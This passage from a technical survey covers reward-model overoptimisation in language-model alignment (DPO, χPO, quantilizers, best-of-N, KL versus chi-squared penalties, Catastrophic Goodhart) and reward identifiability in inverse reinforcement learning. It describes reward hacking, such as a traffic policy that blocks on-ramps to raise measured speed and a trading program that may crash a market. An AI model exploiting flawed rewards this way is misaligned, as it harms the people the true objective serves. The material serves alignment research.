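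Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO as a remedy. It adds an adjustable number for each logged reply to account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. In their 2025 experiments, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. DPO lowered accuracy in several subjects, including law and biology. AuxDPO also did better than DPO on two smaller models. These results support the method, but the experiments did not include HyPO or vary coverage, and the extra numbers could help for reasons other than the one in the theory.

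### Reaching replies that nobody compared

A limited form can also help, because it lets comparisons carry over to unseen replies. Song and colleagues use this to explain why DPO training often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the data.

Their example has three replies with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and a reference policy that picks each a third of the time. People compare only the first two. The published reward weights are (10, 1), which would make the third reply the worst. The stated conclusion that training correctly raises the third reply's probability requires weights of (1, 10), which give the replies rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10.

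With those weights, people prefer the second reply to the first 99% of the time, and the fitted reward difference is 4.5. Moving from the second reply to the third changes the features by the same amount as moving from the first to the second, so the learned reward correctly puts the third reply another 4.5 higher. With β = 1, the trained policy picks the third reply 98.9% of the time. The second reply's share falls from 33% to about 1%, even though it wins nearly all its comparisons, because the third reply is better.

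The third reply is absent from the comparison data, so its density ratio is infinite, but feature coverage is complete. Song and colleagues confirmed the effect in a simulation with 100 replies, 16 features and 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 replies. Both RLHF and DPO raised the probability of the best reply, which was not in the data, and lowered the probability of the preferred replies in the data.

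They then removed the shared features, so that comparisons of some replies carried no information about others. This simulation had 500 replies with random rewards between −10 and 10, and the data covered half of them. DPO still raised the average probability of the uncovered half, though nothing in the data distinguished its good replies from its bad ones. The probability of preferred replies can therefore fall both when the model extrapolates correctly and when it drifts toward replies the data doesn't cover, and a developer cannot tell from the training loss which has happened.

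## Limiting how far a policy may move from its data

A developer who cannot get more data can still restrict the policy. A guarantee normally has to allow for every policy the optimiser might return, and limiting the optimiser reduces the number of such policies. If no permitted policy has a density ratio above 10, then 10 can replace all-policy concentrability in the bound, but the guarantee then compares the result only with other permitted policies.

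Four common limits allow very different ratios. In the table, the data comes from the reference policy and R is the range of the learned reward.

| Limit | Largest density ratio | Example with R = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer that keeps the top share q | 1/q | 10 at q = 0.1 |
| Best-of-N sampling | N | 10 at N = 10 |
| Chi-squared penalty with weight β | 1 + R/β | 11 at β = 0.1 |
| KL penalty with weight β | e^(R/β) | about 22,000 at β = 0.1 |

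### Quantilizers

A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's actions by learned reward, keeps the top share q of the probability, and picks from that share at random. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains the motivation with a program that maximises its stock market winnings even if that causes a crash.

The guarantee covers any harm that the learned reward leaves out, provided the harm is never negative. A quantilizer takes any action at most 1/q times as often as the reference policy does, so its average harm is at most 1/q times the reference policy's. If a human trader's plans crash the market once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 that uses the trader as its reference policy crashes it at most once in a thousand times.

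In the three-action example, the reference policy picks A 90% of the time, B 9.9% and C 0.1%, and the learned reward overrates C. With q = 0.1, the top tenth consists of B and C, so the quantilizer picks B 99% of the time and C 1%, which gives a true reward of 0.79. The average overestimate rises tenfold, from 0.0009 to 0.009, which is the most the cap allows. With q = 0.01 the true reward falls to 0.73, and with q = 0.001 the quantilizer always picks C.

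Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal in a certain sense. Suppose the developer knows only that the reference policy's average hidden cost is small, and wants the new policy's average cost to be at most ten times the reference policy's, whatever the cost function is. If the new policy took some action more than ten times as often as the reference policy, a cost attached to that action alone would break the limit. So the new policy can take each action at most ten times as often. To get the highest learned reward under that cap, it takes the best-scoring actions ten times as often as the reference policy does, working down the ranking until the probabilities add up to 1. *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends the method when it is easy to specify a safe policy but hard to say anything about the cost.

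The guarantee is only as good as the reference policy. *When to use quantilization* assumes that a teacher may forget to include some failures in the reward function but should not leave out mistakes that the teacher often makes. The guarantee also depends on what counts as one action. Quantilizing each of 20 steps separately with q = 0.1 can make a whole plan 10²⁰ times as likely as it is under the reference policy, whereas quantilizing over complete plans makes it at most 10 times as likely.

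### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N needs only samples and scores, not a list of actions. In the three-action example, it returns C if any of the N draws is C, and returns A only if every draw is A. Its expected true reward is therefore 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.999ᴺ − 0.2 × 0.9ᴺ.

| N | Picks A | Picks B | Picks C | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
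| 10 | 35% | 64% | 1.0% | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 33 | 3% | 94% | 3.2% | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0% | 90% | 9.5% | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 300 | 0% | 74% | 26% | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 37% | 63% | 0.93 | 0.36 |

By 300 draws the whole gain has gone.

In their paper on best-of-N, Huang and colleagues prove a bound on regret with the same rise and fall. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, it is

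C/N + √(N × ε²),

where C is the averaged density ratio of a good comparison policy and ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's replies.

The first term accounts for replies with a ratio above N, which N draws will often miss. These make up at most a share C/N of the comparison policy's replies, since otherwise the average ratio would exceed C. The second term is the squared inequality from the first section, with N as the cap on the averaged ratio.

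The best N balances the two terms and gives a regret of about (C × ε²)^(1/3). No method can guarantee better than a quarter of √(C × ε²), but best-of-N doesn't reach that rate. With C = 10 and ε² = 0.0001, regret is 0.1 for best-of-N and 0.03 at the square-root rate, ignoring constants. Halving the regret takes an eightfold reduction in mean squared error for best-of-N, but only a fourfold reduction at the square-root rate. Huang and colleagues construct problems on which best-of-N does no better than its bound, up to logarithmic factors.

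Best-of-N does much better when the comparison policy's largest ratio is small, as well as its average. The chance of missing a good reply then falls exponentially with N, and the regret comes close to the square-root rate. The three-action example meets this condition, since B's ratio is 10.1, and 33 draws miss B only about 3% of the time.

### How much a KL penalty allows

The KL penalty in RLHF averages the logarithm of the density ratio. Because a logarithm grows slowly, the average can stay small while some ratios become very large. Song and colleagues point out that a policy's largest ratio can reach e^(KL/π(y)), where π(y) is the policy's probability of the reply with that ratio.

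For example, suppose the reference policy produces some reply with probability 10⁻⁴⁰, and the trained policy produces it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. The ratio of the two probabilities is 10³⁸, but the KL divergence is only 0.87. The ratio averaged over the trained policy's replies, which a chi-squared penalty would limit, is about 10³⁶.

A small KL divergence gives some protection without any coverage assumption, provided the true reward has a limited range. By Pinsker's inequality, the true reward can fall by at most √(KL/2) times that range, so a divergence of 0.02 limits the fall to a tenth of the range. At a divergence of 2, the limit is the entire range, and the summarisation models that Song and colleagues trained had divergences far above 2.

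### Heavy-tailed errors

Limiting KL divergence from the reference policy no longer protects against errors in the learned reward if those errors can be arbitrarily large and very large ones are not rare enough. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average learned reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the true reward is light-tailed, those policies do no better on it than the reference policy in the limit of zero divergence.

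The proof works by making extreme scores slightly more common. Suppose the chance that a reply's score exceeds t is 1/t³. Raising the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds at least 10 to the average score, at a KL divergence of 0.15. Raising the probability of scores above a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, but at a divergence of only 0.0003. If the chance of exceeding t is e^(−t) instead, each of these changes requires a divergence of about 10, so using more extreme scores doesn't reduce the divergence.

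If the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues prove similar results for a policy that picks at random among replies scoring above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the errors are independent and heavy-tailed, and the true reward has a sufficiently lighter tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true reward back to its starting value. A quantilizer with a fixed q still has its guarantee, but shrinking q towards zero eventually removes any gain in average true reward.

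Independence between the error and the true reward is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The error averages zero at every level of true reward, but it is nonzero only for middling replies, those with true rewards between −1 and 1. Both the true reward and the error have light tails, yet selecting for ever higher scores brings the true reward back to average, because nearly all the extreme scores belong to middling replies with large positive errors.

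To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, for the smaller model on random text and for the larger one on 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring text found nothing extreme. Using the search's best result 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

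This is only moderate evidence against heavy tails in those two models, because the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. It also doesn't explain why optimising against small reward models eventually lowers true quality, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is dependence between error and quality.

They also caution that a policy with a huge score and a tiny divergence is only one of many high-scoring policies, and training may not find it. Limiting the range of the learned reward rules out such a policy. But when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed, as trading profits are, clipping gives the agent no reason to avoid making a loss larger once it passes the clipping limit.

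### Chi-squared penalties

A chi-squared penalty limits the averaged density ratio directly. The policy maximises

average learned reward − (β/2) × (averaged density ratio − 1).

The best policy gives each reply a density ratio of (r − λ)/β, where r is the reply's learned reward, or zero if this expression is negative. The constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Equal increases in reward add equal amounts to the ratio, whereas under a KL penalty they multiply it by equal factors.

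In the three-action example, the learned rewards of A, B and C are 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. A KL penalty weak enough to make B ten times as likely relative to A also makes C a hundred times as likely relative to A. With a chi-squared penalty at β = 0.02, B's ratio is 9.9 and C's is only 19.9. At their best settings for true reward, the four limits compare as follows:

| Limit | Best setting | C's density ratio | True reward |
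|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | q = 0.1 | 10 | 0.79 |
| Chi-squared penalty | β = 0.02 | 20 | 0.79 |
| Best-of-N | N = 33 | 32 | 0.77 |
| KL penalty | β = 0.085 | 54 | 0.67 |

Finding these settings takes knowledge of the true rewards. The theory of the chi-squared penalty suggests a setting that needs less. The squared inequality says that a policy with averaged ratio C has an average error of at most ε√C. The penalty grows in proportion to C itself, so it eventually overtakes the error, and ε√C − (β/2)C is never more than ε²/(2β), whichever policy the optimiser picks. Putting this into the three-bracket sum for regret gives

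regret ≤ ε√C\* + (β/2)C\* + ε²/(2β),

where C\* is the averaged ratio of the comparison policy alone. With β = ε/√C\*, the total is 2ε√C\*, only eight times the lower bound that applies to every method. In the example this formula sets β at 0.009, and the true reward is 0.78. A KL penalty has no such guarantee, because the averaged ratio can be exponentially larger than the KL divergence.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to preference data with a one-line change to DPO. Its method, χPO, replaces the logarithm of the density ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm, and clips the resulting reward differences. The number of preference pairs χPO needs depends on how well the data covers a single comparison policy, rather than all policies.

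The theorem assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, that both replies in each pair come from the reference policy, and that the model can represent the best policy under the new penalty. It also assumes that the implicit rewards have a limited range. The bound contains a factor of e^(2R) for true rewards between 0 and R, and the best β depends on C\*, which the developer doesn't know. If preferences can be circular, no method can rely on coverage of a single policy alone.

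*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* illustrates the difference with four replies. One is safe, has a true reward of 0.5 and makes up half the reference policy's output. Two others are rare. One of them has a true reward of 1 and the other 0, but the developer doesn't know which. The fourth also has a true reward of 0.

With 1,000 comparisons and a probability of 1 in 2,000 for each rare reply, about 14% of datasets contain neither rare reply, and the fitted reward model may mix the two up. If it does, DPO with β = 0.05 picks the worthless rare reply 96% of the time. χPO with the same β picks it about 0.5% of the time and the safe reply 99%. DPO does better here with a larger β, and its loss is about 0.03 at β = 0.15, but it fails at every β in a more elaborate version of the example.

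The researchers also trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline. The table gives win rates averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

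At the standard setting, in the first row, the difference is within the noise. But χPO degrades far less at bad settings, although its win rate also fell after four passes at β = 0.05. The researchers call the experiments preliminary.

### Tasks with many steps

Limiting how far a policy's choices may change limits everything it does when there is only one decision, but over many steps, small changes in each choice can lead to very different states. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated insulin pump whose learned reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the original policy in its choices, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

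They therefore apply the chi-squared penalty to occupancy measures, which include the states a policy reaches. Let r be the correlation between learned and true reward over the state-action pairs that the original policy visits. Measure each reward's gain over the original policy in standard deviations, also taken under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (learned gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

where χ² is the averaged density ratio of the occupancy measures, minus 1. The theorem requires the new policy to visit only pairs that the original policy sometimes visits. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action choices alone can give a lower bound of this kind.

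In the three-action example, r is 0.89. For the quantilizer with q = 0.1, χ² is 9 and the formula guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.11, and it actually rises by 0.17. For a policy that always picks C, χ² is 999 and the formula allows a fall of up to 0.55, close to the actual fall of 0.52.

The correlation is hard to measure, however, because a sample may contain no C. The learned and true rewards then agree perfectly on that sample, so r appears to be 1 and the formula gives a penalty of zero.

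Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on five tasks. In the traffic task, the true reward depends on commuting times, but the program maximises average speed by blocking the on-ramps to a motorway. The table gives median true rewards over five runs, at the best penalty weight for each method.

| Task | Original policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
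| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model replies | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Much of the improvement seems to come from using occupancy measures. A KL penalty on occupancy scored −48.9 on the insulin task, nearly as good as chi-squared, and a KL penalty on the states visited gave the best result on the pandemic task. For language models, a whole reply counts as a single decision, so penalizing occupancy is the same as penalizing the action distribution, and chi-squared's gain over KL was small. Choosing the best penalty weight required the true reward, so in practice a developer would have to choose it some other way. The developer would also have to train a separate classifier to estimate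 the occupancy ratios, as the researchers did.

### Best-of-N reconsidered

The chi-squared penalty also works without any training. Huang and colleagues propose an alternative to best-of-N that draws N replies, uses their scores to estimate λ, and then accepts each reply in a second batch with a probability proportional to (r − λ)/β. Because β sets the limit on the density ratio, a larger N makes the sampling more accurate without weakening the limit. On a set of school maths problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the new method's did not fall.

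Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, note that well-tuned best-of-N nevertheless mostly beat the chi-squared method in those experiments, on either accuracy or the number of samples. They argue that the earlier theory used the wrong measures. Developers usually judge replies by their win rate, the share of comparisons they win against another model's replies. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score changes the scores' mean squared error but not which reply best-of-N picks.

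Another paper replaces mean squared error with the share of reply pairs that the learned reward puts in the wrong order, counting each tie as half an error. Under this measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves the best possible regret in win rate, while the chi-squared method can do arbitrarily worse than the paper's new alternative. The two papers' results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions and measure different losses.

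Best-of-N can still perform badly when N is large. In the three-action example, the learned reward misorders only 0.2% of pairs, yet best-of-N's win rate against the reference policy peaks at about 91% with 38 draws and falls to 35% with a thousand. Sriraman and Block's alternative penalises the total probability a policy gives to replies in excess of M times their reference probability. Keeping that excess near zero is almost the same as a hard cap of M, and they prove that performance then does not decay as N grows.

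### The coverage principle

All these limits start from a reference policy, so the outputs that policy makes likely determine how much optimisation can achieve. A language model's reference policy comes from pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Chen and colleagues study which properties of the pre-trained model predict later success.

When a task has right and wrong answers and a perfect checker, best-of-N with about N draws can fall short of a good comparison policy. The shortfall is roughly the share of that policy's answers that are at least N times as likely under the policy as under the model. If the model gives right answers a total probability of one in a million, a thousand draws will almost never include one. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem because it can only reward answers the model produces, although Chen and colleagues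 say the theory there is less well understood.

Developers usually judge pre-training by *cross-entropy*, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to real text. This equals the KL divergence from the data to the model plus a constant that is the same for every model. An average can improve while rare texts become much less likely. Suppose 1% of the data consists of worked solutions to a type of problem, and compare two models:

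| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Half as likely as it should be | Almost exactly right |
| Probability of a worked solution | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| KL divergence from the data | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Chance of a solution in 100 draws | 63% | 1 in a million |

Model 2 has the lower cross-entropy but is nearly useless for finding solutions. Chen and colleagues observed a milder version of this on a graph-reasoning task. KL divergence kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and for large N, coverage predicted success better than KL divergence did.

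Cross-entropy can also make a model's coverage look worse than it is. If a rare event is missing from the training data, a model that matches the observed frequencies gives it a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, even though the model covers everything except that event. Chen and colleagues prove that, with a model class that can represent the data, next-token training improves coverage faster than it improves cross-entropy, and without the same dependence on the length of the text. They call this the *coverage principle*. The principle is about coverage of the training data, so it helps with a later task only if that data contains good answers.

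### The cost of a limit

If a limit caps the density ratio at K, the trained policy can give a reply with reference probability p a probability of at most K × p, whether the reply is good or bad. Model 2's worked solutions have a reference probability of 1 in 100 million, so even the ratio of 22,000 that a KL penalty permits at β = 0.1 would raise them only to about 1 in 5,000. A chi-squared penalty with the same β would raise them only to about 1 in 9 million.

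If C's learned reward of 1.0 in the three-action example is correct, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 loses about 0.2 compared with always picking C, because it picks C only 1% of the time. A policy that picks C with probability c and B otherwise loses 0.7c if C is bad and 0.2(1 − c) if C is good. Whatever c is, the loss is at least about 0.16 in one of the two cases, so tightening or loosening the limit only changes which mistake is worse.

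In the pandemic task, the best penalty raised the true reward from −12.26 to −10.24, while a policy trained directly on the true reward reached −2.65. The limit prevented the collapse to −29.57, but it allowed only about a fifth of the possible improvement.

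## When demonstrations determine a reward function

Reward labels and comparisons record people's judgments of outcomes. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead looks for a reward function that would explain an expert's behaviour. A program could copy the expert directly, but the copied policy may be useless once the environment changes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that predicting behaviour in a changed environment requires the expert's actual rewards, not just any rewards that fit the observed behaviour.

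### Different rewards, same behaviour

Demonstrations never determine a reward completely. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Adding 1 to every reward does too, but only if the policy can't affect how long the task lasts, as *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) notes. If a machine's owner could end the task by scrapping it, an extra 1 per period would give them a reason to keep it running.

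*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) restates a theorem from Ng and Russell (2000) that a reward function fits an optimal expert's policy exactly when no other action in any state is worth more than the expert's. Many reward functions can satisfy these inequalities. Suppose replacing a machine costs its owner 0.5, and we see the owner always keep good machines and always replace worn ones. Even if we know the rewards for keeping machines, this behavior fits any replacement cost up to 1.11, and it also fits the owner being paid up to 1 for each replacement.

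Potential shaping is a less obvious source of ambiguity. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that if we give every state a score, we can add γ times the next state's score minus the current state's score to each reward without changing which policies are best. Over a whole run, these changes cancel except for the starting state's score, which no policy can affect. With a score of 0 for a good machine and 2 for a worn one, keeping a good machine earns 1.9 instead of 1, keeping a worn one earns 0 instead of 0.2, and replacing a worn one earns −2.5 instead of −0.5. The best return from a good machine is still 5.34 because its score is 0.

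### An expert who makes mistakes

Many methods assume an expert who makes mistakes, but makes costly ones less often. In the usual model, the expert maximises reward plus λ times the *entropy* of the policy, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices. The expert then picks action a in state s with probability

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ),

where Q is the value of the action and V the value of the state, both including the entropy bonus. An action worth λ less than another is about 2.7 times rarer.

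Cao and colleagues' first theorem describes every reward that fits such a policy when the environment, γ and λ are known. It follows in four steps:

1. Taking logarithms gives λ ln π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s).
2. The value of an action is its reward r(s,a) plus γ times the average of V over the next state.
3. Substituting and rearranging gives r(s,a) = λ ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γ × (average V of the next state). Once we know V, we know the reward.
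4. The policy says nothing about V. Choose any number v(s) for each state, put these in place of V, and the resulting reward has v as its value function and π as its optimal policy.

Step 4 needs a proof, because the reward built from v might have had some other value function. Let g(s) be the gap between its true value function and v, divided by λ. The definition of the value function then gives

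exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a|s) × exp(γ × average g of the next state),

summed over actions. The right-hand side is at most exp(γ × max g), so the largest gap is at most γ times itself. As γ is below 1, the largest gap can't be positive. By the same argument the smallest can't be negative, so every gap is zero.

With λ = 0.5, the machine's owner keeps a good machine 90% of the time and replaces a worn one 53% of the time. Three of the rewards that produce exactly this behaviour are:

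| Choice | Probability | True reward | Reward with v = 0 for both states | Reward with v = 0 for good, 10 for worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep good | 90.3% | 1 | −0.05 | −4.55 |
| Replace good | 9.7% | −0.5 | −1.17 | −1.17 |
| Keep worn | 46.6% | 0.2 | −0.38 | 0.62 |
| Replace worn | 53.4% | −0.5 | −0.31 | 9.69 |

In the last column, keeping a good machine looks terrible, but it gives an even chance of ending up with a worn one, which is now very valuable.

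All these rewards differ only by potential shaping. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that the policy depends only on differences in value between actions in the same state, so demonstrations, however many, cannot reveal a change that shifts all of those values equally. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved a version of it in 2002. A convention such as v = 0 picks out one reward but gives no reason to think it is the expert's.

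### Where the theorem assumes full coverage

The theorem states one coverage assumption, that the policy gives every action positive probability. If an action had zero probability, step 1 would take the logarithm of zero. The entropy model guarantees positive probabilities, but other models of imperfect experts don't. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the reward may no longer be identifiable up to potential shaping if the entropy is replaced by a measure that lets the expert give some actions zero probability, or if the expert must also obey safety constraints.

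The other assumption comes just before the theorem, where Cao and colleagues explain how an observer would learn the policy. The estimate of π(a|s) is the share of visits to s on which the expert chose a. It converges to the true value if the expert visits every state infinitely often. Learning the transition probabilities requires infinitely many visits to every state-action pair. Both conditions hold if some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, since this expert eventually tries every action. This is the reachability clause from the earlier table, and it sets no bound on how long the learning takes.

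Suppose a problem has 10 states and 4 actions, and therefore 40 rewards. The four action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies three independent numbers per state, or 30 in all. That leaves 10 free numbers, one v(s) for each state. If the expert never visits 6 of the states, the demonstrations supply only 12 numbers, which leaves 28 free. In general, with n states, k actions and m visited states, nk − m(k − 1) numbers are free.

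Of these 28 numbers, 10 are the same potential shaping as before, which can't change the ranking of policies in this environment. The other 18 are the expert's unknown choices in the 6 unvisited states, and different guesses about them can change which policy is best there. If no policy can reach those states, this doesn't matter until someone starts the system in one of them or changes the environment. If the states are reachable and the expert just didn't visit them, a policy optimised for the learned reward may go straight to them.

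### Rare actions

The formula becomes unreliable well before any probability reaches zero. Suppose the expert takes some action with probability 0.001 and we observe 500 visits to the state. The chance of never seeing the action is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. With λ = 1, the possible results are:

| Times seen | Chance | Estimated ln π | Error in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | −∞ | −∞ |
| 1 | 30% | −6.2 | 0.7 too high |
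| 2 | 8% | −5.5 | 1.4 too high |

The true logarithm is −6.9, and every possible count gives an estimate that is off by at least 0.7. Reducing the error to about 0.1 takes around 100 sightings of the action, which requires around 100,000 visits to the state.

A common fix is to add one to every count. With four actions, an action never seen then gets a probability of 1/504 and a logarithm of −6.2, which is tolerable here. But an unseen action with a true probability of one in a million would also get −6.2 instead of −13.8, because the smoothing rule determines how bad an unseen action looks.

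Demonstrations from a nearly perfect expert make the best action clear but show almost nothing about how bad the alternatives are, because the expert rarely takes them. If one of two actions is worth 1 less than the other, an expert with λ = 0.5 picks the worse one 12% of the time, but an expert with λ = 0.1 picks it about once in 22,000 visits to that state.

### What other kinds of data determine

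Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extend this analysis to other data sources. They let the reward depend on the next state as well as on the state and action, which adds another ambiguity: reward can move between the possible outcomes of an action as long as the average stays the same. For unlimited data in one fixed environment, their results include:

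| Data | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| A noisy expert's policy in every state | Potential shaping, and how reward is split between an action's outcomes |
| A noisy expert's trajectories | The same, plus every reward on transitions that can't be reached from the start |
| An optimal expert's trajectories | Almost everything except which actions are best in the visited states |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with equal scores for all starting states, and unreachable transitions |
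| Noisy comparisons of all trajectory fragments | Only rewards on impossible transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of all trajectory fragments | At least the scale, and in some environments much more |

The reward is less tightly determined when the learner sees only the expert's behaviour (second row) than when it is given the policy (first row). The gap is larger with an optimal expert, because such an expert may never visit some reachable states. Rewards in those states can vary greatly, but not without limit, since entering them must not look better than what the expert did.

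Under the Bradley–Terry model, noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones, because the share of people choosing the better option shows how much better it is. Error-free answers give only the order. Suppose three outcomes rank X, Y, Z from worst to best. Rewards of 1, 4 and 10 fit that order, and so do 1, 4 and 5. An even gamble between X and Z is worth 5.5 with the first set of rewards and 3 with the second, while Y is worth 4 in both, so the order doesn't settle whether to prefer the gamble to a certain Y.

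The strong result for fragments also depends on two conditions that few datasets come close to meeting. The data must compare every possible fragment, including ones that begin in the middle of a task, and people's mistakes must have exactly the assumed form.

Whether ambiguity in the reward matters depends on what the reward is used for. Skalse and colleagues call a use tolerant of a data source if every reward that fits the data gives the same answer. Computing an optimal policy for the same environment is tolerant of nearly all the sources they study, with error-free comparisons as the notable exception. The ambiguity is therefore usually harmless when the goal is to match the expert in the same environment, but copying the expert might have been enough for that.

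### When the environment changes

Suppose the owner buys a new model of machine that never wears out if kept. Under the true reward, the best policy is to keep it forever, for a return of 10. The reward in the last column of the machine table explained the old behaviour exactly, but it gives −4.55 for keeping a good machine and −1.17 for replacing it. An optimiser using that reward would replace a good machine every period, for a true return of −5.

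Potential shaping is harmless in every environment if one recomputes it with the new transition probabilities, but the −4.55 was computed with the old chance of wear. A reward that depends on the next state could avoid this problem, but demonstrations don't determine such a reward. For example, keeping a good machine might earn 1 whatever happens, or it might earn −98 if the machine stays good and 100 if it wears out. Both rewards average 1 with the old machine, but the new machine always stays good, so the second reward now averages −98. Skalse and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can leave a learner with any average reward at the state-action pairs whose transition probabilities have changed.

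*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) finds the same kind of failure with rewards built from known features. Its example uses two grid layouts. A reward taught in the first layout works in both, but a reward taught in the second, even with unlimited feedback, can fail in the first.

### Learning from a second environment

A second environment can also remove the ambiguity. Suppose we also watch the owner with the new machine, and the owner keeps a good machine 95.3% of the time. Both actions now lead to a good machine, so only the immediate rewards can explain the preference, and they differ by λ ln(0.953/0.047) = 1.5. The same calculation for the old machine gives 1.12. The 0.38 gap between these results must be the expected loss from wear, which is 0.9 × 0.5 times the difference in value between a good machine and a worn one, so that difference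 is 0.85. Putting any two values 0.85 apart into the formula gives all four rewards correctly, up to a constant.

Cao and colleagues prove in general that two experts with the same reward determine it up to a constant if their environments or discount factors differ enough. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether they differ enough. Each state-action pair gives one linear equation linking the two experts' value functions, which together contain twice as many unknowns as there are states. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank of the matrix of these equations is one less than the number of unknowns. The machine has two states and therefore four unknowns, so the required rank is 3.

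Two experts in the same environment can be enough to determine the reward function if one is more patient than the other, meaning it has a higher discount factor, and if actions have sufficiently varied effects on the next state. In a grid of 100 squares, Rolland and colleagues recovered the reward from demonstrations under two levels of randomness in the movements, and also from demonstrations with two discount factors.

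The test assumes that we know both policies everywhere, but we needed less in the machine example. The new model doesn't wear out, so its record never includes a worn machine. The old record does cover all four choices, and the new record supplies the single missing number. A state-action pair absent from both records would still have an unknown reward, and adding environments would help only if the expert reached that pair in one of them.

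Some rewards cannot be identified from demonstrations, however many experts we observe. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any problem with a variable that changes independently of everything else, such as the weather. An expert who loves sunny days behaves the same as one who doesn't care, because neither can change the weather. This ambiguity is harmless until someone builds a system that can affect the variable.

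Amin and Singh let the observer design the environments. They assume that the expert is optimal and that reward depends only on the state. The observer first offers the expert choices between pairs of states, in one knockout tournament to find the best state and another to find the worst. The expert then chooses between staying in a given state and a gamble between the best and the worst, and the observer adjusts the odds to locate each state's reward on that scale. All states can be tested at once, so the observer needs only about 24 environments to locate the rewards of 100 states to within a thousandth.

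That number assumes the observer sees the expert's whole policy in each environment. If we see only trajectories, each run in the gamble stage shows only one choice, because the expert either stays put or moves permanently to the best or worst state. We would then need a separate run from each of the other 98 states in each of those environments. Amin and Singh's more realistic test uses mazes on a ten-by-ten grid, with one state worth 10 and five worth 1. With a single maze, even the best combination of maze and method left an error of more than 5 in at least one state's reward.

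### Environments that differ too little

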